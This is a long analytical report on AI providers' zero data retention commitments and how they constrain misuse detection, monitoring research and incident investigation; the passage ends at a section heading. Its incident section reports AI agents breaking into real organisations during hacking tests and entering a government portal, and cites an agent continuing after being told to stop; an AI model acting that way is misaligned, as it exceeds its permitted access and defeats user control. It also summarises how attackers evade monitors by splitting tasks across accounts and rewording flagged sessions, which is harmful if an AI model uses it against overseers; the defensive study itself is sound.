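# Zero data retention, enterprise privacy commitments and the detection of AI incidents

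## What do zero data retention and other enterprise privacy commitments promise?

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a commitment by an AI model provider not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. It is aimed at businesses, which mostly reach models through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one firm's software send requests to another's. Many of these businesses handle material that the law or their contracts require them to keep private, such as bank records or patient notes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI all offer ZDR or something close to it, alongside weaker commitments that are easy to mistake for it.

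Those prompts and outputs are also the evidence a provider would want if somebody used its model to plan a crime, or if the model misbehaved. A per-request classifier automatically scores one prompt and its answer as the provider processes them, so it needs no stored history. Cross-request detection looks for patterns over many requests, sessions or accounts, which requires some memory of the earlier ones. Retrospective review goes back through past records after a new clue, a new detector or an outside report, so the provider must have kept the records themselves.

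The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose AI models with high-impact capabilities. Post-market monitoring means gathering information about a model's use and effects after the provider has placed it on the market. A serious incident is an event that is directly or indirectly tied to an AI model or system and causes one of the grave harms listed in EU law, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of general-purpose models can show compliance with the Act through the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code of July 2025. The Code sets deadlines for its signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission office that supervises them.

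### The records one request can leave

The content of an API request is the text, images and files in the prompt and the output. If an insurer's claims software sends OpenAI's API a scanned accident report and asks for a summary, the content is the scan, the instruction and the summary. Everything else, such as the time of the request, its size and the account that sent it, is metadata.

The provider may keep a copy of the content in its abuse-monitoring log, a temporary store of prompts and outputs used to find misuse. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API this way and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may also hold data derived from the content, such as classifier outputs.

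Application state is a separate record of the data a feature saves in order to work. If the insurer uses the Responses API, an interface that can keep track of a conversation, OpenAI stores the response for at least 30 days unless the insurer switches storage off. Uploaded files and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them. When a job runs in the background, OpenAI keeps the answer on disk for roughly ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. OpenAI may also cache the numerical intermediate results of reading a prompt, in encrypted form on the machine that did the work, for up to 24 hours, so that processing the same prompt again takes less computation.

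A provider can keep the scores that automated checks give a request for longer than it keeps the text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ZDR, to enforce its usage policy. When the classifiers flag an ordinary business customer's chat as a violation, Anthropic can keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* For the last five of those years, Anthropic could know that a customer's chat was flagged without being able to read it.

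Providers keep account and billing data under every arrangement, because ZDR covers only content. OpenAI calls this system data, a category that also includes usage statistics, support requests and the schema of a structured output, which is the template of field names a customer uses to set the form of an answer. A template can reveal what the software is for, as it would if the insurer's had a field named "suspected_fraud". Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns health-care customers to keep patient information out of these templates, which Anthropic caches separately from messages for up to 24 hours after their last use.

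The insurer may keep its own log of the exchange. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to build safety monitoring that uses prompts and outputs held in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which the provider receives only a limited safety signal, such as a category and a severity. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* likewise leaves the data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control.

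### Six promises that differ

A customer can hold almost any one of the following commitments without the others, and each has its own conditions.

The promise not to train on customer data is the most common and the easiest to get. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless a customer opts in. Microsoft makes the same promise for the OpenAI and other models it sells through its Foundry service, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* makes it for models on Google's cloud. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* treats training as a separate control with its own opt-out, which a customer can use without ZDR. These promises don't limit storage, so a provider can keep a prompt in a log for a month without using it for training.

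A promise of no human review limits who reads the content, but the provider may still store it. Under Microsoft's ordinary procedure, algorithms look for signs of recurring abuse and select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs, which AI models then review. Where necessary, Microsoft employees also review the content, fetching individual records by request number from secured workstations after a manager approves the access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees work there too. Customers who meet extra eligibility criteria can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring, which removes both the human review and the storage that supports it, though automated review at the moment of the request may continue. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

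Under its standard online terms, Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts and let authorised employees read them. Customers who have separately signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from both by default when they use ordinary Google models. The chance that a Google employee will read a prompt can therefore depend on a contract that the customer's developers may never have seen. OpenAI has an arrangement that separates retention from human review more clearly. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off", it stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages but excludes that content from human review unless the law requires it.

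Businesses get limited retention by default, usually 30 days. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Mistral keeps them for 30 rolling days, according to a privacy policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The 30-day figure for Microsoft comes from a support answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), and the consultancy IntuitionLabs still gave it in September 2026. For its ordinary models, Google keeps prompts for up to 90 days, but only those its classifiers find suspicious. Anthropic's documents are not entirely consistent about the default. Its developer documentation of September 2026 says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default except for certain advanced models, but refers to the commercial policy for standard terms, which includes the 30-day period. The longer period is therefore the safer assumption.

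ZDR usually needs the provider's approval. OpenAI requires customers to get prior approval and accept further conditions, after which they choose between ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep content out of the abuse-monitoring log, with a narrow exception for images and files. ZDR also turns off storage on the main text interfaces, even if the customer's code is set to store content. In return, the customer takes responsibility for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any legally required moderation and reporting. Anthropic approves ZDR separately for each organisation, so a company with several accounts must have it enabled on each. Anthropic also checks eligibility before it enables ZDR for Claude Code, its programming agent, on the Enterprise plan. Mistral AI asks applicants to explain their legitimate reasons, decides at its own discretion, and does not offer ZDR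 on its chat application, le Chat. IntuitionLabs reports that only Microsoft customers on an Enterprise Agreement or a Microsoft Customer Agreement can apply.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives customers more of the choice. Its Bedrock service offers models from several makers, and AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting with a mode named "none", under which AWS writes nothing to durable storage. Customers can set this mode without applying. It holds only in the region where they set it, and unconfigured regions use each model's own default, which is easy to overlook. If a model requires retention, Bedrock rejects the request with an error. Customers need approval only if they want to use such a model with ZDR, and AWS and the model's maker decide this together for each account and model.

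Google Cloud has no single setting for zero data retention (ZDR). A customer has to disable caching to disk, leave session resumption off for live audio and video, set storage to false on one of the interfaces (the default is true), and avoid features that store data regardless of settings. Even then, Google may hold cached data in memory for a time, as may Anthropic, whose definition of ZDR concerns content "at rest", meaning on durable storage, after the response has been sent. Google uses the term more loosely for its "Google Frontier Models", a category that in November 2026 contained only a cyber-permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon. For these models, it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Google describes these logs as adhering to ZDR standards for customers with a master agreement, because its terms give it no right of human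 review over them.

Some providers let customers choose the region where their data is stored but may still process it elsewhere. OpenAI offers regional storage in ten regions, but in seven of them, including the United Kingdom and Japan, it commits only to storing content locally and may process it elsewhere. System data can leave the region in all ten. To use a region outside the United States, customers must first qualify for one of the abuse-monitoring controls, and OpenAI charges 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. With Microsoft's "Global" deployments, stored data, including data stored for abuse monitoring, stays in the customer's geography, but processing can happen wherever Microsoft runs the model.

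Customers who encrypt stored data with their own keys can cut off access to it by withdrawing the key. These keys generally protect the records that the customer chose to create. OpenAI applies them to application state, and Microsoft offers them for data stored by features such as file upload. Google does not offer them for its abuse-monitoring logs or on-disk caches. A company that encrypts its uploaded files with its own key may therefore still have prompts in a safety log that the key does not protect.

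### Whose instructions the provider follows

For business use, the provider normally acts as a data processor, which in EU data-protection law is a company that handles personal data on behalf of another and on its instructions. The customer is the data controller and decides why and how the data is processed. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* divides the roles this way.

Abuse monitoring fits the processor role badly, since a provider that searches prompts for violations of its own rules is acting for its own purposes. According to ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Abuse Monitoring as Controller*, Mistral acts as an independent controller whenever it reviews API use for abuse, except where the customer has ZDR. AWS instead treats the monitoring as something the customer instructs it to do. A customer who selects the mode that permits human review is, in AWS's words, "explicitly instructing"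 it to retain the content for that purpose. A customer who wants the model has little choice about giving this instruction.

The data processor also depends on which service the customer uses to reach the model. Anthropic is the processor for its Claude models on the Claude API and in Microsoft Foundry, while AWS is the processor on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud offers both kinds of service, with Anthropic managing some Claude models there and Google managing others. A ZDR agreement with Anthropic does not cover services where another company is the processor.

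### The exceptions

Every ZDR arrangement has exceptions, the least controversial of which is for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI scans image and file inputs on submission and keeps any image that its classifier flags as potential CSAM for manual review, even under ZDR, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may store and review a flagged Bedrock input or output only to determine whether it is CSAM, and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

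Legal duties also override the contract. Anthropic says ZDR does not cover legal holds (duties to preserve data for a legal proceeding) and reserves the right to retain whatever data the law requires.

Features that must store state are the exception that a customer is most likely to trigger by accident. Anthropic's batch service, which runs large numbers of requests in the background, keeps data for 29 days, and the containers in which Claude executes code keep data for up to 30. Anthropic does not block these features for ZDR customers. It treats using them as a choice to give up ZDR for the data involved, so a developer who adds code execution to an application can remove the protection from those requests without warning. Anthropic's separate arrangement for American health-care data does return an error when software requests a feature it does not cover, so the lack of one under ZDR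 is a design decision. At OpenAI, too, ineligible interfaces may continue to store state after a customer enables ZDR. When a model checks its answer against Google Search, Google keeps queries derived from users' prompts for up to three days. With Google Maps, it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. Customers who use these functions cannot turn the storage off.

Third-party tools move content outside the provider's control during a request. If the insurer's assistant calls an outside service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to external tools, whatever it sends falls under that service's retention policy. When Claude fetches a web page, the publisher may log the address and other details of the request.

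Providers can also withdraw a model from ZDR. Anthropic does so through a general rule of June 2026, which sets 30-day retention for what it calls covered models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule on every platform that offers them. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw models for individual customers after written notice. Under one variant, Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag as a potential violation and have people read it. OpenAI limits Safety Retention to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

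Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard ZDR terms differ most in how they treat flagged content in general. If an automated safety system flags a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years without notifying the customer first. Under OpenAI's terms, a flag does not by itself let OpenAI keep the content, except for CSAM images. Anthropic therefore promises ZDR customers no storage only as long as no classifier flags their content, even by mistake. Anthropic's exception is useful for safety because it preserves evidence in the cases that per-request checks happen to catch.

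### The terms side by side

These terms change so quickly that an undated comparison would be misleading. On 3 June 2026, AWS still said that abuse detection on Bedrock was fully automated, that inputs and outputs were not stored, and that no people had access to them. By November, AWS was keeping all traffic to three of Anthropic's models for up to 30 days, and its employees could read some of it.

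| Provider and date of terms | Default retention | Zero-retention option | Who may read flagged content | Main exceptions to zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, 6 November 2026 | Abuse-monitoring log up to 30 days; application state varies by feature | ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, on approval | Under ZDR, OpenAI staff for suspected CSAM images only; under Safety Retention, OpenAI staff | CSAM images; interfaces that store state; models withdrawn from ZDR for a particular customer |
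| Anthropic API, 2 November 2026 (default period: June 2026) | Deletion within 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | ZDR on approval, for each organisation | For covered models, a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | Flagged content up to 2 years; legal duties; covered models; features that store state |
| Google Cloud, 23 November 2026 | Ordinary Google models: suspicious prompts up to 90 days. Frontier models: up to 30 days. Other makers' "Advanced AI" models: all traffic up to 30 days | Master agreement plus the customer's own settings; for "Advanced AI", approval by the model's maker | Authorised Google employees, with exemptions under a master agreement for Google's own models | Search and Maps functions; some agent products |
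| Microsoft Foundry, 1 May 2026 (30-day figure: February 2025) | Up to 30 days | Modified abuse monitoring, on application | Authorised Microsoft employees | Features that store state; pressure to accept human review after severe or recurring abuse |
| AWS Bedrock, 23 November 2026 | Depends on the model: from nothing to all traffic for up to 30 days | Mode "none", set by the customer; approval for models that require retention | AWS staff; the model's maker does not receive the content | Apparent CSAM |
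| Mistral AI API, undated | 30 rolling days; with the Agents API, until the account closes | ZDR on request, at Mistral's discretion | Mistral, as independent controller | No ZDR on le Chat |

Data retention can depend more on the platform a customer uses to reach a model than on the company that built it. When a customer with ZDR uses GPT Astra, OpenAI's flagship, through OpenAI's own API, OpenAI keeps no content in its abuse-monitoring log. Google Cloud classes Astra as "Advanced AI" and logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the project has obtained an exemption. On Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic to OpenAI's commercial models that classifiers flag, also for up to 30 days. It does not share this traffic with OpenAI, so the company that knows most about how people misuse the model cannot read the suspicious prompts.

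## Which kinds of detection need stored prompts and outputs?

Providers detect misuse in stages, and ZDR affects each stage differently. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible sequence for a hypothetical developer. Classifiers check every request and answer, block any they classify as harmful, and log the incident. If a user keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans them. In the worst cases, a person reviews the logged incidents and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also collects jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and retrains its classifiers on them every 24 hours.

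A provider may also have to link several accounts to the same person, search old traffic after learning something new, or work out why an incident happened. The table lists the minimum data each stage needs. A running score is a number that the provider updates after each request, so it can delete the text and keep only the score.

| Stage | What the provider needs | Does it survive ZDR? |
|---|---|---|
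| Blocking by a per-request classifier | Nothing stored | Yes |
| Adding up suspicion within an account | A running score | Yes, if the contract lets the provider keep scores |
| Reading an account's requests together | The content of that account's requests | Only for the history that the customer's software sends again |
| Linking accounts by billing or login data | Account data and running scores | Yes |
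| Linking accounts by what they wrote | The content of several customers | No |
| Human confirmation of a flag | The flagged content and its context | Not at OpenAI, except for suspected CSAM images; partly at Anthropic, which may keep flagged content |
| Retrospective review | Past content, often from several customers | No |
| Reconstruction of the cause | The whole exchange in order, including tool results | Only if the customer kept a log and shares it |

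### Blocking a request as it arrives

A per-request classifier can block a prompt before the model answers, or an answer before the customer receives it, and the provider can then delete both. OpenAI says its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* adds that they run without human intervention. ZDR does not weaken detection at this stage if the harm is evident from one request.

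One request can contain a lot of history, however. Software that calls a model through an API often resends the whole conversation with each new message, because the model has no memory between calls. A classifier can then check the earlier messages even though the provider never stored them.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested a range of such checks. Some read only the agent's latest message, and others read the whole conversation so far. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools such as an email program. In some transcripts the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In others, a tool's result contained a malicious instruction (prompt injection). Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on the split tasks. The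 AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A provider can run monitors of this kind under ZDR because they read only the current conversation.

The same benchmark gives a reason for caution about blocking. Pramod and colleagues checked whether a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. For split tasks, this window had a median length of ten messages, and every monitor was poor at flagging within it. A later flag can still lead to a ban, but it can't bring back data the agent has already sent to somebody. The transcripts are also partly artificial, since one model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools.

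The resent history does not carry over when the user opens a new conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest preparation for an attack.

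*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a classifier recognises such fragments one at a time. The researchers generated difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse, and had a weaker model break them into harmless-looking parts. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier from Meta, reached an AUC of only 0.60 on the parts, against 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The fragments therefore remained much harder to recognise than the jailbreaks, even though the classifier had been trained on a sample of the attack, which a real provider would not have in advance.

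### Adding up weak evidence

A small calculation with invented figures shows why several requests can reveal what one can't. It assumes that requests are independent of each other once we know whether the account is malicious.

Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier finds the same feature in every request from one account. The feature is 1.3 times as likely to occur in a malicious user's request as in a harmless user's. By Bayes' rule, each request multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 1.3.

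| What the provider has combined | Factor on the odds | Odds that the account is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One request | 1.3 | About 1.3 in 100,000 |
| Fifty requests from one account | About 498,000 | About 5 to 1 |
| Ten requests from each of five unlinked accounts | About 14 for each account | About 1.4 in 10,000 for each account |

No single request would justify a second look, but an account that has sent fifty such requests is probably malicious. If the same person spreads the fifty over five accounts that the provider can't connect, each account looks harmless.

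The provider can do this calculation by keeping only one number for each account, and can delete every prompt as soon as the classifier has scored it. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each request adds about 0.26 to a score that starts at about −11.5. The score passes zero, which means even odds, at the 44th request.

Researchers have built detectors on this principle, though mostly for single conversations. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a cumulative sum, a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s to notice when a process has changed. After each turn t of the conversation it computes

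G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + L(t) − k)

where L(t) is the log-odds that the turn is risky and k is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. In a harmless conversation L(t) stays close to k and the sum stays near zero. During an attack it climbs, and the system raises an alarm once it reaches a set threshold. The floor at zero matters, because without it a long innocent stretch would push the sum far below zero and an attacker could use up that credit later.

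How a detector combines the scores for each turn makes a large difference. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) criticises detectors that take a weighted average. An average can never be higher than its highest term, so fifty mildly suspicious turns average out as mildly suspicious. The paper proposes a formula that needs a few numbers and no language model. The formula adds together the highest single risk, a measure of how persistently risk recurs and the number of risk categories that appear. It caught 90.8% of the 588 attacks in a set of 10,654 conversations and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations.

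ZDR contracts seem to allow such scores. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results for ZDR customers, and OpenAI indicates that its safety systems already return a signal for the type of activity they detect. But OpenAI also describes those systems as assessing each interaction individually, so by August 2026 it had apparently done little to accumulate those signals across interactions.

A provider that only needs to add up scores across requests can store the scores without the prompts and outputs. It needs the text to rescore old requests with a better detector, link accounts by what their users wrote, have a person confirm a flag or find the root cause of an incident, because these tasks depend on information the score leaves out.

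### Why the real gain is smaller

Real requests aren't independent, so the calculation greatly overstates the evidence. If the fifty requests come from five tasks, and the ten requests within each task are near-copies, the provider has about five pieces of evidence. The odds then rise by a factor of 3.7, to 3.7 in 100,000, whereas treating all fifty requests as independent gives odds of 5 to 1. A provider that relies on the higher figure will ban people for sending similar requests repeatedly.

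Requests can also be correlated because one harmless explanation covers them all. Suppose the feature is that a request concerns security flaws, and one harmless account in 1,000 belongs to somebody who finds such flaws for a living. Fifty of these requests establish that the user either works in security or is an attacker. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, about 100 belong to honest security workers, so the odds that the user is an attacker stop rising at about 1 in 100, however many similar requests follow. To get further, the provider needs evidence that a running total of the same feature can't supply, such as whether the user has permission to test the systems they are testing.

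A business customer's API account may carry the traffic of thousands of the customer's own users, whose harmless requests lower the account's score. Scoring works properly only if the customer's software passes on an identifier for each user. Brown and colleagues assume in their experiments that the provider can trace all queries to one person, which is a strong assumption for a bank's chatbot.

### Reading an account's requests together

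If the provider keeps the text, it can use a model to assess how requests relate to each other, which it can't do by adding up separate scores. Houze's two conversations are suspicious because the second is a natural next step after the first.

Brown and colleagues measured the gain from judging a user's prompts together instead of one at a time. For each simulated user, they drew a history of 10 to 400 queries and kept up to 30 that the trained Llama-Guard had scored as most harmful. A model then read these prompts together and labelled the user as harmful or benign. With the trained Llama-Guard as the judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on how well the judging model reasons about the combined prompts.

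Which prompts were kept also mattered. A simpler version that kept only the most recent queries worked when about half of them were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in many innocent ones, which displaced the harmful ones. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better, though adding enough innocent queries still raised the number of false alarms considerably. Thirty prompts per user is far less than a full log, but it is still more than ZDR allows, and the method selects prompts that look sensitive.

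A longer record does not always improve detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of presenting the same traffic to one judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6: each session separately, the full log of all sessions in order, and a memory of 50 fragments that a ranking program had selected for being unusual. The test contained 26 attacks spread over many sessions, 14 harmless scenarios designed to look like attacks, and 14 plainly harmless ones.

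| What the judge read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, rewritten set | Harmless look-alikes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

On the first set, the judge that read each session alone caught every attack but also flagged most of the look-alikes. For the second set, another model reworded the sessions that this judge had flagged until it let them pass, which worked for 90 of 113 sessions. The single-session judge then missed nearly half the attacks. The judge with the full log did no better. It caught five of the twelve attacks that the single-session judge missed, but missed six that the single-session judge caught, apparently because so many innocent-looking sessions surrounded the suspicious ones.

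The short memory did best on the rewritten set, with 19 attacks, and raised the fewest false alarms. The ranking could easily change, because the study used one family of models and 26 attacks, and Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of tool. He himself presents the study as a first characterisation. The result still gives some reason to think that a provider could get most of the benefit from a small selection of content, which is relevant to any compromise with customers. However, the provider has to make that selection while the text is still available, and the 50 fragments are themselves content.

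A summary keeps more information than a score but less than the full text. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents (2025)* describes monitors that summarise each interaction, then combine the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. This improved detection for computer-using agents, and the gains were larger when a stronger model did the monitoring. A summary preserves enough meaning for a model to connect one session with the next. That also makes a summary of a patient's notes or a planned merger about as confidential as the original, so a customer with ZDR would have good grounds to object if the provider kept it.

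### Linking accounts

If the five accounts in the illustration share a payment card, the provider can add up their scores and return to odds of about 5 to 1 without reading anything. ZDR doesn't prevent this, because the provider still has the account data. Identity checks also help, and the developer imagined by Clymer and colleagues uses them to make it hard for a banned user to open new accounts. But somebody who divides work among accounts to avoid notice will probably also avoid sharing a payment card. The provider can then link the accounts only by the similarity of their activity.

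In a later paper with the same lead author, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for this similarity as requests arrive:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts of similar meaning lie close together.
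3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters and adds the request to the nearest one, or opens a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious texts, whichever account they came from. When several moderately suspicious texts have accumulated, or when the new request is itself suspicious but falls short of refusal, a language model reads the related texts together and decides whether to allow the request.

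Comparing a request with a few cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with all earlier traffic, and the computationally intensive fourth step rarely runs. The extra delay was therefore negligible for about 99% of the traffic.

Brown and colleagues simulated attackers who split cybersecurity exercises among accounts, so that each account received a narrow task that looked like routine engineering. The ordinary monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack, although it caught essentially every attack whose parts all appeared in one conversation. This contrast is useful for judging ZDR because a provider can often still check a single conversation without storing anything.

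They then hid the attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats and compared the new monitor with the ordinary one. Both used GPT-4.1 mini as the judging model. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75.0% with a false-alarm rate of 2.72%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At a looser setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% with 4.30% false alarms, while the ordinary one had 9.01% false alarms at the same detection rate. The new monitor also caught attacks earlier. Near the slow end of the distribution, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before it caught them, compared with 37 under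 an ordinary monitor that also caught fewer attacks.

An improvement of about ten percentage points is useful, but the paper also reports that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A large provider presumably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, so the gain in practice could be smaller. However, six testers who knew how the monitor worked attacked it for two months, and it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same attempt across sessions and accounts. Anthropic also bases its case for its 30-day rule partly on repeated attempts of this kind. Requests became more likely to be flagged as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas more text within one conversation stopped helping fairly early. Determined testers could still delay detection by disguising related tasks.

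This monitor needs more data than any method that works within one account, because it keeps text from many customers and, in the last step, a model reads one customer's text alongside another's. A provider could try to keep only the embeddings and scores, which would still show that several accounts were doing similar things. But honest customers often do similar work, and without the texts no model or person could tell a coordinated attack from five companies following the same tutorial.

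### Confirming a flag

Because malicious users are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly harmless people. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack, the 1.20% false-alarm rate in *Peak + Accumulation* would produce about 1,200 false alarms for each real attack. The result from the fifty requests in the illustration is far better, but odds of 5 to 1 still mean that about one in six accounts with that score is harmless. Mistakenly banning a hospital that has built the model into its software could do serious harm.

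A second, more careful model can remove many false alarms, as the last step of the clustering monitor does, but it also needs the text. A person deciding whether to ban a user or report them to the police will usually want to see the flagged exchange and enough of what came before it to tell a training exercise from a real attack. The provider must keep this text until the reviewer gets to it, which may take days.

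At OpenAI, ZDR rules this out except under the CSAM exception, so it is up to the customer to investigate in its own systems and choose whether to share what it finds. This works well if the customer has a rogue employee or a stolen key, but badly if the customer is the attacker.

Anthropic's ZDR terms allow more of this stage, because the company may retain content that its classifiers flag. But if an account's running score crosses the threshold at the 44th request, the provider can keep content only from then on, and the first 43 requests are lost unless the customer's software sent them again. The reviewer would have one mildly suspicious prompt and a high score. An exception for flagged content therefore works much better for misuse that a classifier recognises at once than for misuse that emerges gradually.

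### Searching old records

Reviewing past activity with a better detector requires the old text. Suppose a new detector in the illustration finds a feature that is 1.5 times as likely in malicious requests, compared with 1.3 times for the old detector. An account would reach even odds of being malicious after 29 requests instead of 44. A provider with stored prompts can run the new detector over them and find accounts that the old one missed. A provider that kept only the scores can't convert the old total into a new one, because the total doesn't reflect features that the old detector ignored, so it has to start the count again with the next request.

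The same problem limits the daily updates in Clymer and colleagues' sequence, in which the developer pays people to report jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if they are cheap enough for an amateur attacker. Retraining protects the model against a new jailbreak from the next day. To find out who used it last month, and what they obtained, the developer would have to search the stored prompts and outputs of every customer. ZDR rules out that search. It also removes a source of new training examples, since the developer can't train on a jailbreak if it kept no copy.

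An outside tip is a little easier to use. If investigators name an account, the provider can look up when it was active, how much it used the model and whether a classifier ever flagged it. These facts may justify a suspension, but they don't show what the user asked or whether the model helped.

ZDR also makes it harder to learn how much a detector misses. Providers estimate this by sampling traffic that the detector let through and checking it more carefully. Without content from ZDR customers, they have to rely on test data or on customers with ordinary retention, who may use the model for quite different work than ZDR customers do. Even with ordinary retention, most providers delete unflagged prompts after about 30 days, and an incident can easily take longer to come to light.

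### Reconstructing the cause

When an AI agent does damage, the provider has to find the cause. The user may have asked for the damage, someone else may have planted an instruction in a document the agent opened, or the model may have misjudged its task without anyone asking for harm. OpenAI lists an example of the third cause, an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop, among the risks that develop over several interactions. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and banning the user would be unjust in the last two cases.

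A risk score can't separate these causes. Experiments by Pramod and colleagues suggest that this is difficult even for monitors that have the text. Monitors that judged whether the conversation's content was harmful reached an AUC of only 0.52 on prompt injection, hardly better than chance, while monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. Judging the actions shows that something went wrong, but to explain it, an investigator has to trace who sent each message, to whom and in what order.

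In one of their transcripts, the agent drafted a fraudulent email at message 14 to collect passwords, decided to send it at message 25, and sent the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A record that began with the final action would miss the decision 43 messages earlier, when somebody could have prevented most of the harm.

Investigators would often also want to rerun the exchange to see whether the model repeats the mistake and whether changing the instructions prevents it. This requires the exact input, the model version and its settings. Model output is usually partly random, so a rerun may produce a different answer, and only the stored output shows what the model originally did. Tool results come from the customer's systems and reach the provider only as part of the prompts. Once the provider has deleted those prompts, the customer's log may hold the only copy, and if the customer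 recorded just the final answers, nobody can reconstruct the event.

One customer's records can't always show what caused an incident. If an agent deletes files at one company, the cause may be that company's software. The model is a more likely cause if similar agents have done the same at twenty companies, but the provider would need comparable records from all of them to notice the pattern.

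## What do past incidents show about the value of stored records?

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how providers use records after something goes wrong. In two of them, outside users used Anthropic's Claude models for espionage. In two others, models broke into real organisations while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their hacking skills. In the fifth, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal during a research task.

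Every entry in the last column of the table is an inference that applies the provider's usual ZDR terms as if the traffic had come from a ZDR customer.

| Incident | First clue, and who had it | Records the provider then used | Time from event to discovery | What ZDR would have left (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic's own detection, triggered by sustained activity | Claude usage across the group's accounts, over ten days | Not stated; detected in mid-September 2025 | Account data, request rates, scores and flagged sessions; probably not the full list of targets |
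| GTG-10007, espionage against about 50 organisations, 2026 | Anthropic does not say | Not itemised; Anthropic describes sessions, tool use and saved files | Not stated; disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | The same, with little to connect the group's separate projects |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion | Files the agents left outside OpenAI, system logs, then stored test runs | 9 days until OpenAI made the link | The evidence for the link, though in the customer's hands; little to explain the cause |
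| Three break-ins by Claude models, disclosed July 2026 | OpenAI's public disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to look | 141,006 stored test runs | At least 85 days for the earliest | Scores, and the content of any flagged runs; nothing else to search |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; the access took place on 18 June | Account and timing data; the portal's own logs |

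### Espionage through ordinary accounts

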